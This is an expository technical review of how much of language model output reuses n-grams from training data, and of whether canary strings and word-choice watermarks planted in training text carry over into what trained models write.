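# New and reused n-grams in language model output, and whether watermarks in training data carry over

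## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of it, much of it from the web. Some of that text may carry a planted signal, which is a mark someone added to detect later whether a model trained on it. The mark can be a random string of characters or a bias in word choice too faint for readers to notice. The question is whether a model trained on such text reproduces the signal in its own writing.

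Marked text in training data has carried over into model output in at least one well-known case. In 2022 a unique hexadecimal string (a "canary string") was added to BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks for language models, so that developers could filter the material out of their training data. The string still turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, also reproduce it. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro gives the string reliably.

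A watermark in the choice of words is a harder and more pressing case than a canary string, which is long and fixed and which a tester can ask for by name. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required AI providers who serve its market to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models will comply by using a secret key and the few preceding words to choose between two words that would do equally well. Other large developers signed the same code of practice as Anthropic. Text marked in this way will end up on the web, and later models will train on it, some of them deliberately. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) looks at "distillation", in which a rival collects a closed model's answers and trains a competing model on them. A watermark that survived the training would be evidence of distillation.

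### Tokens and n-grams

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and it often counts the space before a word as part of the token. In an example from the tutorial *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, splits "Tokenization" into two tokens but keeps "is" as one.

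An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Here is the sentence "Tokenization is the hard part", cut both ways:

| Unit | 2-grams | 3-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Words (5) | Tokenization is; is the; the hard; hard part | Tokenization is the; is the hard; the hard part |
| Tokens (6) | Token+ization; ization+is; is+the; the+hard; hard+part | Token+ization+is; ization+is+the; is+the+hard; the+hard+part |

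A text of N units contains N − n + 1 overlapping n-grams, so replacing the single word "the" changes all three of the word 3-grams.

Studies count n-grams in different units. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, counted words, with punctuation marks as separate items. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, counted tokens. The difference is modest for long n-grams. GPT-2's training text has about 1.1 tokens per word, so a 10-gram of tokens covers roughly nine words. The difference matters more for short n-grams, because a single word can span several tokens. "Tokenization" is two tokens, so a model that writes this familiar word has already reused a 2-gram.

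### Training corpus and held-out text

A model's training corpus is the text it learned from. Confirming that an n-gram is new to a model requires searching that corpus, and most leading developers keep theirs private. For this reason, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) limits its main study to models with a known corpus. The most direct measurements therefore concern older models: GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words, and the Pythia models, trained on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens.

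A raw count of reused n-grams means little by itself, because people also reuse common phrases, such as the 5-gram "at the end of the", without copying anyone. Researchers therefore use held-out text as a baseline. This is human writing of the same kind as the training data but not included in it. If the model's output shares more n-grams with the training data than the held-out text does, the model is reusing more than a human writer of such text would.

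The baseline works only if the held-out text is new, and web collections contain many duplicates. Merrill and colleagues found that 2.4% of the 1,000-token documents in the Pile's held-out set also appeared in full in its training set, so they instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date.

### How a model writes

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores ℓ into probabilities:

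p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A decoding method, a rule outside the trained network, then picks one token. The program appends it to the text and repeats the process.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and" and the vocabulary has only five tokens.

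| Next token | Pure sampling | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 40% | 57.1% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| wet | 30% | 42.9% | 35.3% | 31.6% |
| windy | 15% | 0 | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| dark | 10% | 0 | 0 | 3.5% |
| still | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |

Pure sampling draws from the model's unaltered probabilities. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 100%. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, "grey" and "wet" reach only 70%, which is below p, so "windy" is kept too. After a prompt like "2 + 2 =", top-p may keep a single token, while top-k with k = 40 still keeps forty. Lowering the temperature excludes no tokens but makes the most probable ones more likely. Setting T = 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results, and as T approaches zero,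 the probability of "grey" approaches 100%. Beam search tracks several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable.

Pure sampling is rarely practical for studying what models write, since it tends to produce incoherent text. McCoy and colleagues mainly used top-k sampling with k = 40, following the developers of GPT-2.

Decoding affects planted signals in two ways. A word-choice watermark enters the text at this step, when a secret key replaces the random choice of words. Decoding can also hide what a model has learned. Suppose training on marked text raises the probability of "still" in this position from 5% to 6%, but two other words remain more likely. Under top-k sampling with k = 2, the model never writes "still" here, so a person could read a great deal of its output without finding the change. Someone who can see the probabilities could find it immediately.

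### Coins and p-values

Claims to have detected a planted signal are nearly always stated as p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 65 heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the p-value is the probability of getting 65 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.0018.

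*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses these same numbers for a watermark. Each token is a toss, and heads means that the token is on the "green list", the tokens that the watermark favours at that point in the text, chosen using a secret key. If the list covers half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in text written without knowledge of the key should be green, and 65 in 100 would be suspicious.

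How much evidence there is matters as much as how strong the bias is. Take a coin that comes up heads 55% of the time:

| Tosses | Heads | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | about 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 550 | about 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | about 10⁻²³ |

The bias is the same in every row. So a minute p-value may come from a faint signal and a great deal of text, and tests on trained models do use a great deal of text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, scored between 225,000 and 600,000 tokens in their main experiments. (Papers in this field often print the base-10 logarithm, so that −5 stands for a p-value of 10⁻⁵.)

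Before looking at a result, a tester chooses a threshold and counts any p-value below it as a detection. With a threshold of 0.01, a valid test raises a false alarm for about one in a hundred models that weren't trained on watermarked text. The probability that a model with a p-value of 0.01 was trained on watermarked text isn't necessarily 99%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test. A p-value of 0.4 means that this test, with this much text, found nothing unusual, but it doesn't rule out training on watermarked text. All these calculations assume that the tosses are independent, which is easily untrue when text is repetitive.

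### The argument in four sentences

There is a simple and rather appealing argument that word-choice watermarks must carry over:

1. Most of the short n-grams that a language model writes already occur in its training corpus.
2. Some watermarks consist of a bias in which token completes a short n-gram.
3. A model that trains on watermarked text should therefore write some of the biased n-grams again.
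4. So whoever holds the key can detect the watermark in what the model writes.

The first sentence has good support. Merrill and colleagues found that only 8% of the token 2-grams in the largest Pythia model's output were new, compared with 93% of the 10-grams. The second sentence is true by design for a widely used family of watermarks.

Reuse of short n-grams from the training corpus makes it possible for a watermark to carry over, but does not show that it does. An n-gram in the corpus may not occur in the watermarked part. "Is the" appears in many unmarked documents, and a model that writes it most likely learned it from those. Sander and colleagues point out that a trace can appear only on n-grams that were in the watermarked training text, because the key generates an unrelated green list for each preceding context. Even for those n-grams, the model must have learned the watermark's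 bias despite what the unmarked text taught it about the same few words.

The last step is also weaker than it looks, because detecting the watermark may be like detecting from a few hundred tosses that a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time. Chang and colleagues find that when detection from a model's output depends on the same short contexts recurring, it gets much worse as the watermark's contexts get longer. It also loses most of its power if a model generated the training text at low temperature.

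If the argument fails for some watermark, other planted signals may still carry over. The BIG-bench string is far longer than the n-grams in the first sentence, and models reproduce it. Chang and colleagues later detect training on watermarked text with a method that does not need any exact n-gram to recur.

### Three senses of "carry over"

Part of the disagreement over whether planted signals carry over comes from the phrase itself, which covers at least three different findings.

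The weakest claim is that training leaves a trace in the model's probabilities. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark "radioactive" in this sense if a model trained on the marked text inherits a detectable token bias. A tester can look for the bias without having the model write anything, by feeding it watermarked text and checking whether its next-token predictions lean towards the tokens that the key favours. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) compares a suspect model's token probabilities with those of a second model, and reports detection even when the marked text makes up less than 0.001% of the training corpus. These tests require open access, meaning that the tester can see the model's token predictions. Many commercial models offer only closed access, where the tester sees only the text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models* (2025) notes that this rules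 out direct tests of the model's loss, a measure computed from the hidden probabilities.

A stronger claim is that the trace appears in a model's answers to prompts that a tester chose to bring it out. Closed access is enough to test this, but the tester may need many prompts. In their closed-access test, Sander and colleagues prompted the suspect model with instructions from the watermarked source, collected about 1.5 million tokens of answers, and scored only the tokens that followed a context likely to have been in the marked data. People who get a model to recite the BIG-bench string do something similar on a small scale.

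A watermark can be detectable in a model's predictions but not in the text it generates. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 watermarked exam questions. The median p-value over five runs was about 8 × 10⁻⁹ from the model's predictions, which is overwhelming evidence of the watermark, but 0.36 from its generated text, which is no real evidence. The paper also tests another kind of planted signal, in which chosen pairs of words appear together more often than they naturally would. That signal reached a p-value of about 0.0001 from generated text alone, after 20,000 requests to write a question and answer.

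The strongest claim is that the model's ordinary output is watermarked, so that a reader could test a single text. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a watermark carries over. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn to write this way under favourable conditions, without a special decoding method. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports an experiment in which student models trained on 40,000 passages from a watermarked teacher. The teacher's detector flagged 79% to 81% of the students' own texts, against about 1.4% for students of an unmarked teacher. However, all of the fine-tuning text came from the teacher. Sander and colleagues considered a developer whose data contains only some watermarked text, and found the leftover signal "hardly detectable in plain output text".

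"A reader" also needs qualifying, because only someone with the key, or with access to a detector that uses it, can run the test. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer such a detector for Claude's watermark. The detector in *WoE Wrote It?* runs on the owner's private copy of the watermarked model.

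## What counts as a new n-gram and how it is counted

The argument that watermarks in training data carry over relies on the finding that most of the short n-grams a model writes already occur in its training corpus. To measure this, researchers have to decide what counts as an occurrence, search hundreds of billions of tokens for runs of any length, and find human writing to compare with the model's. Depending on their choices, the same text, with the same matches in the same corpus, can be reported as 12% copied or as 98% new.

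### n-novelty and the longest match

The n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in a given corpus. Merrill and colleagues plot it as a curve against n. One sentence in their paper mistakenly defines it as the proportion of n-grams that "also occurred" in the corpus, but the introduction, the worked example and the formula all use the share that did not occur. Anyone who relies on the mistaken definition will read every figure in the paper backwards.

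Their other measure is the non-novel suffix length (NNSL). The NNSL at a given position in the text is the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurs somewhere in the corpus.

Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of two documents, `hello$world$`, in which each character is a token and the dollar sign marks the end of a document. They check the text "lloyd" against it.

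| Position | Token | Longest run ending here that occurs in the corpus | NNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l | l | 1 |
| 2 | l | ll | 2 |
| 3 | o | llo | 3 |
| 4 | y | none | 0 |
| 5 | d | d | 1 |

The mean NNSL is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The n-novelty, the share of n-grams that are new, is 1/5 for single characters (y is new), 2/4 for 2-grams (oy and yd), 2/3 for 3-grams (loy and oyd) and 2/2 for 4-grams.

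Those fractions also follow from the NNSL column alone. The n-gram that ends at a position is new exactly when the NNSL there is below n, so the first step is to count the positions where it is. That count is too high by n − 1. No n-gram ends at the first n − 1 positions, because too little text precedes them, but their NNSL is always below n. For a text of N tokens, then:

n-novelty = (positions with NNSL below n − (n − 1)) / (N − (n − 1))

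In "lloyd", four positions have an NNSL below 3, which gives (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. One pass through a text therefore yields the whole curve. For a collection of texts, Merrill and colleagues add up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

McCoy and colleagues earlier used a "pointwise duplication score", which is the size of the smallest new n-gram that ends at a given word. For example, the score for "be" in "these rules will not be" is 4 if "be", "not be" and "will not be" have all occurred before but "rules will not be" has not.

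This score is NNSL plus one, provided that both measures search only the corpus. If the longest run that ends at a given word and occurs in the corpus has L words, then the run of L + 1 words ending there is new. It is also the smallest new n-gram ending there, because any part of a run that occurs in the corpus occurs there too. In "lloyd", the y has an NNSL of 0 and a score of 1, and the d has an NNSL of 1 and a score of 2, for "yd". The first three letters have no score because no new n-gram ends at them. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same quantity, a token's "effective n", which is one plus the length of the longest matching run that ends just before the token.

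Long copied passages affect the averages very differently, though. If a model copies a text of 1,000 tokens in full, the NNSL rises from 1 to 1,000 and averages about 500. One such text in a hundred adds about five to the overall mean. To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues cap every score at 5 before averaging, but this treats a copied five-word phrase like a copied page. The capped score better measures everyday reuse of short phrases, which is what matters for a word-choice watermark. Mean NNSL is better for detecting whether a model sometimes copies at length.

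### Searching the corpus

McCoy and colleagues could match n-grams by brute force in GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, but this is impractical for the Pile, which is about thirty times larger. Listing every n-gram in advance is also impractical because the table grows almost exponentially with n. Liu, Min and colleagues estimate that a table of just the 5-grams in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would take up 28 terabytes.

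Their tool, infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the corpus. The program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions, in that order. For `hello$world$`, with the dollar sign sorted before the letters, the result is:

| Starts at | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 12 | `$` |
| 6 | `$world$` |
| 11 | `d$` |
| 2 | `ello$world$` |
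| 1 | `hello$world$` |
| 10 | `ld$` |
| 3 | `llo$world$` |
| 4 | `lo$world$` |
| 5 | `o$world$` |
| 8 | `orld$` |
| 9 | `rld$` |
| 7 | `world$` |

All occurrences of a string are now next to each other in the list. Three neighbouring suffixes begin with "l", so "l" occurs three times. To find the first and last of them, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the one it is looking for, and repeats. Doubling the corpus adds one step, and a trillion tokens take about forty. Infini-gram uses two bytes for each token and five for each starting position, or seven bytes per token in total. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts an n-gram of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average.

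A single search can also find the longest match. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this to trace a chatbot's answer to its training data while the user waits. Suppose we look up "lloyd" in the list above. The string is not there, but the search ends where it would go, between `llo$world$` and `lo$world$`. The longest match is always the opening of one of these two neighbours, and here it is "llo". Repeating the search from each position in "lloyd" gives the lengths 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1. These are the lengths of matches that start at each position. NNSL measures matches that end there, but both give the same n-novelty.

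OLMoTrace covers all 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct trained on, including the 1.6 billion from the final stage that turned it into an assistant. The index has 12 parts, so each token of the answer requires 40 steps × 2 disk reads × 12 parts = 960 reads. Tracing a 458-token answer takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

From all the longest matches, OLMoTrace keeps one for every 20 tokens in the answer, choosing those whose words are rarest taken together. It also drops matches that run across the end of a sentence. The passages it highlights don't measure novelty, because they leave out most common phrases, which make up most of what a model reuses. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model to write the passage.

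Merrill and colleagues' Rusty-DAWG instead uses a compacted directed acyclic word graph, a network of states joined by arrows in which every path from the start spells a string that occurs in the corpus. The program reads the text one token at a time and tracks the longest run ending at the current token that occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd", it follows the arrows for l, l and o to reach a match of length three. No arrow continues "llo" with y, so the program follows a failure arrow to the state for a shorter ending of the run and tries y again. It repeats this until nothing remains and the NNSL is 0, then starts again with d. The match grows by at most one token per step and every failure shortens it, so there cannot be more failures than tokens read. The running time therefore depends on the length of the text and not on the size of the corpus.

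This faster index needs about 29 bytes per token, compared with seven for a suffix array. It would need twice as much if it were not "compacted", which means that each stretch without branches is stored as a single arrow. For the Pile's 334 billion tokens, Merrill and colleagues split the documents into 30 shards, built a 327-gigabyte graph for each on a separate cloud machine in 24 hours, and took the longest match found in any shard. With the graphs stored on slow disks, they could check 100 to 1,000 tokens per second. Checking 500 generated documents of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take between eight minutes and an hour and a half in total.

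The later tools all returned to some form of suffix array. In practice, disk reads take up most of the time, and a much smaller index is worth a search of forty steps. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compress the array and the text together into an index 44% the size of the original text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including web crawls from early 2025, but a long query can take up to 25 seconds. (They put Rusty-DAWG's index at 29 times the size of its text, apparently mistaking bytes per token for a multiple. Its 30 graphs total less than ten terabytes, for 1.3 terabytes of text.) In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) keep a coarse outline of the sorted list in memory, so an exact search needs only one disk read. It runs about 33 times faster than infini-gram, but only for queries up to a length fixed in advance.

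Far more tools than corpora are open to the public. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, know of only one publicly searchable index of a training corpus on this scale, infini-gram's.

### Choices that change the result

Counting words and counting tokens give different results, most obviously at n = 1. GPT-2 coined the word "Swissified", which McCoy and colleagues count as a new 1-gram. A token count finds almost no new 1-grams, because the model builds such words from tokens that appear many times in its training data. An index built on tokens also works with only one tokenizer, so Liu, Min and colleagues had to index the Pile again to study a second family of models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) counts words because it compares models with different tokenizers. Xu and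 colleagues avoid the choice between words and tokens by indexing raw bytes. For a word-choice watermark, the relevant unit is the token, because the key acts on tokens.

Studies differ in how they count text that the model repeats from its prompt. If a user asks for an essay about a famous quotation and the model repeats the quotation, McCoy and colleagues count it as duplicated even if it never occurs in the training corpus, because they treat the prompt and the model's earlier output as text it has already seen. Merrill and colleagues search only the corpus. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, subtract from each match the longest stretch that it shares with the prompt. They reason that the model probably copied those words from the prompt, even if they are also on the web. The same quotation can therefore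 count as copied in one study and be discounted in another. McCoy and colleagues report that their results change little if they search only the training set, which makes it safer to compare their figures with those of Merrill and colleagues. This is weaker evidence about chatbots, because their users often paste in text and ask for a revision.

All these searches look for exact matches, so a different capital letter or spelling makes an n-gram new, and one changed word in the middle of a long run splits it in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the effect in program code, where a copier can rename the variables and change nothing else. With passages of seven tokens, OLMoTrace was better than another method, HST, at finding the source, because such short passages rarely contain a renamed variable. Beyond 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell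 30 to 45 percentage points behind HST on a score for how high the true source ranked, because the renaming left only short matching fragments that many other documents share.

Besides exact matches, SoftMatcha 2 finds phrases with a word replaced, inserted or left out, and would rate "bronze medals" as fairly similar to "gold medal". *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) looks for the same information in the corpus, even in paraphrase, rather than matching words. By that standard, much of what an exact search counts as new repeats information already in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues accept this and regard exact novelty as probably an upper bound on novelty of meaning. The difference matters a lot for measuring originality, but exact matching is the right test for a word-choice watermark, because replacing a word in the window with a synonym gives an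 unrelated green list.

The rate of new n-grams also depends on the corpus. A single occurrence makes an n-gram old, so any text looks less novel against the Pile than against GPT-2's much smaller training set. If a model was further trained as an assistant, the search should also cover the examples used in that training. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) includes them. It reports results only for n from 4 to 6, on the grounds that almost no shorter n-grams are new and almost all longer ones are.

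That study also addresses the problem that nonsense scores very well on every measure so far. Merrill and colleagues point out that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" counts as a new 4-gram. The study combines novelty and quality in a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either is low. A text with 80% new n-grams and a quality of 20% gets 32%. This makes sense for judging creative writing, but the combined figure no longer measures how many n-grams came from the corpus.

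### The human baseline

Duplicated documents have little effect on the count itself, because a second copy of a page adds no new n-grams to the corpus, but they can distort the human baseline. If one copy of a web page is in the training set and another is in the held-out set, the held-out copy looks like human writing that repeats a thousand tokens by chance.

Merrill and colleagues found that 13.6% of the Pile's held-out documents share a 100-gram with the training set, and 25% share a 50-gram. The mean NNSL of the held-out text is 29.94. At an average of 500 each, the 2.4% of documents that appear in full in the training set would alone account for about 12 of that. Because the held-out text overlaps so much with the training set, almost any model's output looks original by comparison.

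Merrill and colleagues roughly calculate how long a run of tokens a text could plausibly share with the corpus without copying. Suppose that at 90% of positions in a text, no continuation has a probability above 29%. The chance that a run of n tokens matches one particular run in the corpus is then at most 0.29 to the power 0.9n. The corpus has no more than 334 billion runs of that length, so the chance of matching any of them is at most 334 billion times that bound. At n = 28 the result falls below 1%, so almost every longer run in unduplicated text should be new. The paper gives 23 instead of 28 because the last line of its algebra does not follow from the line before. The assumption is strong, as they concede, and it plainly fails for legal boilerplate. Still, it is hard to see how a quarter of ordinary documents could share 50 tokens in a row with the training set without copying.

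When Merrill and colleagues instead used later Reddit posts and scientific papers, the mean NNSL dropped from 29.94 to 4.74, and the longest match dropped from 1,000 tokens to 66.

Another remedy is to clean the training data. For the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues removed from their copy of the Pile every document that overlapped too much with the held-out text. Their average effective n for human writing, 9.1, corresponds to a mean NNSL of about 8. The tokenizers and the mix of texts differ, so the gap between 8 and 4.74 may not mean much, but both values are far below 30. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning is difficult because an identical sentence in two documents may be contamination or a genuine quotation. Cleaning also removes documents that the model did train on.

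Later text is the better choice for measuring novelty, but Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers, which contain little program code and few software licences. The Pile contains a good deal of code, and many of the long runs that the Pythia models copied were software licences and standard opening lines of code. Some of the difference between model and human text at large n may therefore come from comparing code with prose.

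Recently posted text isn't always original either. Aerni and colleagues used film reviews posted in or after May 2024 as one of their human baselines, and found that the mean overlap with older web text was more than 7%, although the median was zero. They checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap by hand and found that 101 copied older reviews from the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere. Text posted after a recent cutoff may also come from a language model, so relying on recent text gets harder every year.

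### Models with secret corpora

Aerni and colleagues studied GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models from 2024. The training data for these models is private, so they searched for the models' output in a ten-terabyte snapshot of public web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a passage as reproduced if at least 50 characters in a row (roughly ten words) appeared in the snapshot.

Their main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of characters that lie inside such a passage. The overlap rate and n-novelty count different things, so they need not add up to 100%. For example, suppose a text of 500 characters contains a single matching passage of 60. The overlap rate is 60/500, or 12%. The text contains 451 runs of 50 characters, of which only 11 lie within the passage, so its 50-gram novelty is 440/451, or 98%. Both figures are correct, but presenting them side by side would mislead readers.

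The snapshot biases the result towards novelty, because a passage that a model learned from a page published in 2023, or from a licensed book, has no match in the snapshot and counts as new. Aerni and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound on reproduction. The figures are strictly a lower bound only if the models trained on everything in the snapshot, since a match with a page that a model never saw is a coincidence or a common phrase. Some matches are clearly common phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

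Two comparisons help distinguish memorization from coincidence. Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing, so that stock phrases would count equally for people and models. They also asked the models to write news articles about real events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which common phrases alone would not explain.

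The bias is probably small for short n-grams, because ten terabytes of web text will contain nearly every common run of two or three tokens. The bias grows with n, and it is total for text written after the snapshot ends. For example, a snapshot that ends in March 2022 can't show whether a model has repeated a string that someone planted in 2026.

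## How much of what models write is new, by n-gram length

McCoy and colleagues measured the share of new n-grams across the whole range of lengths for GPT-2 and three smaller models, and Merrill and colleagues did the same for Pythia. Both found that the models' 2-grams are seldom new and their 10-grams nearly always are. The studies disagree on whether models reuse more than people do, largely because they generated text differently and chose different human baselines.

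### GPT-2 and three Wikipedia models

McCoy and colleagues tested four models. Three were trained on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. One of these was a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Another was an LSTM, an older type, and the third combined features of both. The fourth model was the largest GPT-2.

Each model received 1,000 prompts from its own held-out text. The Wikipedia models received 512 words per prompt and generated the next 1,000. GPT-2 received and generated about the same amount of text, measured in tokens. The human baseline was the text that came next in the source, so it closely matches the models' text in topic and style.

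Under top-40 sampling, 2% to 3% of the Wikipedia models' word 2-grams were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For 3-grams, the figures were 17% to 22%, compared with 31%. For n = 5 and above, most of the n-grams from all four models were new, and fewer than 5% of their 10-grams were duplicates. The models wrote fewer new n-grams than people did below n = 6, and more above it.

Pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, were also less often new in GPT-2's text (3%) than in human text (5%), whether or not the words were adjacent. However, 67% of GPT-2's sentences had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence has, compared with 65% of human sentences.

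Pure sampling reversed the result for short n-grams, so the models wrote more new n-grams than people did at every length, although some of this novelty is just incoherence.

### Pythia-12B

Merrill and colleagues generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each with the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, using pure sampling and no prompt. Their human baseline was the later Reddit posts and scientific papers. The table shows their results beside those for the Wikipedia models.

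| n | Wikipedia models, top-40 (words) | Human text | Pythia-12B, pure sampling (tokens) | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–3% new | 6% | 8% new | 5% |
| 3 | 17–22% | 31% | – | – |
| 10 | over 95% | lower than the models | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | – | – | 99% | 100% |

Up to n = 4, Pythia's text had slightly more new n-grams than the human text, and from n = 5 onward it had fewer. (The caption of the paper's main graph reverses this, but the abstract, main text and numbers are all consistent with it.) About 7% of Pythia's 10-grams occur in the Pile, compared with 2% of the human ones, so the model reused 10-grams more than three times as often.

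The 500 documents contain about 450,000 100-grams, so the one per cent that occur in the Pile number roughly 4,500, which is a fair amount of copying. The longest matching run was 376 tokens and contains only 277 of these 100-grams, so the matches probably come from more than a dozen separate passages.

### Why the two studies disagree

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and their training data may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. This is possible, since the Pile is about thirty times the size of GPT-2's training text, but decoding and the choice of baseline could account for most of the difference in results.

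Decoding could explain the results for short n-grams. With pure sampling, both studies found that models write more new short n-grams than people do. With top-40 sampling, McCoy and colleagues found that models write fewer than people do, and Merrill and colleagues found the same for Pythia when they restricted the sampling.

The choice of human text for comparison could explain why the two studies differ on long n-grams. Under pure sampling, McCoy and colleagues' models wrote more new n-grams than people at every length, while Pythia did so only up to n = 4. But McCoy and colleagues took their human text from the same collections as the training data. When Merrill and colleagues did the same, using the Pile's held-out set, which has many duplicates, Pythia also wrote more new n-grams than people at every length. It isn't clear how much duplication there was in McCoy and colleagues' human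 text. Wikitext-103 contains long series of near-identical articles, including 159 about editions of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and some of its held-out articles may well belong to such series.

The remaining two differences, corpus size and unit, should both have made new 2-grams much rarer in the Pythia study. An n-gram is less likely to be new when the corpus is larger, and also when the units are tokens, because many token 2-grams are just pieces of a single word. Yet 5% of the human 2-grams in that study were new, nearly the same as the 6% for Wikipedia, even though the Pile has more than 3,000 times as many tokens as Wikitext-103 has words. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study that combined novelty with quality, also searched the Pile and left out n-grams shorter than four because almost none were new. If the Pythia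 study's rates for 2-grams are too high, the evidence that models reuse short n-grams is stronger than it appears.

### Where "short" ends

Padmakumar and colleagues give figures for the lengths in between. They asked Pythia-12B for single lines of poetry and for ways to solve practical problems with everyday objects, using 250 prompts of each kind, five examples per prompt and a temperature of 1. The reference answers came with the two sets of tasks. The percentages are the share of n-grams that don't occur in the Pile.

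| n | Poetry: Pythia-12B | Poetry: references | Problems: Pythia-12B | Problems: references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| 5 | 57% | 51% | 67% | 75% |
| 6 | 75% | 52% | 87% | 91% |

The share of new n-grams in the poetry references hardly changes between n = 5 and n = 6, perhaps because some of the poems are on the web in full. The model's answers to the practical problems had fewer new n-grams than the references at all three lengths.

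Together, these studies show how far one can rely on the claim that models rarely write new short n-grams:

- **n = 1:** Almost no single token is new. Even by words, only 0.22% of GPT-2's output was new to it, or about one word in 450, which is the same as in human text.
- **n = 2:** The claim holds in every measurement, with at most 8% new.
- **n = 3:** It holds more loosely. About four in five of the Wikipedia models' 3-grams were old.
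- **n = 4:** Between a quarter and two fifths of Pythia's 4-grams were new in these tasks, so "rarely" no longer fits.
- **n = 5 and above:** Most n-grams are new.

The premise of the argument that word-choice watermarks must carry over therefore holds if the watermark scores runs of two or three tokens. It does not hold for runs of five, because most five-token runs in a model's output do not occur in its training corpus.

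### Long copies

Most long n-grams are new, but models sometimes copy long passages. McCoy and colleagues found several cases in which everything GPT-2 wrote after a prompt, more than 1,000 words, was in its training data. All four models they tested sometimes copied 100 words or more in a row.

Most of the copied passages occur many times in the training data. A random 100-word run from the training set typically occurs there once, but the runs that the models copied occur more than ten times on average. All three Wikipedia models wrote the same 100-gram, which occurs 56 times. Merrill and colleagues give two more extreme examples from Pythia, each 64 tokens long. One is a passage from the Apache software licence, which occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. The other is a list of Linux sound libraries at the start of a program, which occurs 213,000 times.

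A more recent study, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), suggests that how often a model copies at length depends heavily on the prompt. The study searched the full training corpora of three open models. The largest, OLMo 3 32B, was trained on about six trillion tokens. Comma is a smaller model trained on openly licensed English text, and DFM Decoder is Comma with further training on mostly Danish text. Each model generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each type of prompt, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The ranges below cover the different models and corpora.

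| Prompt | Texts that copy 50 or more tokens in a row | Average longest match |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 13–18 tokens |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 13–18 tokens |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 25–32 tokens |
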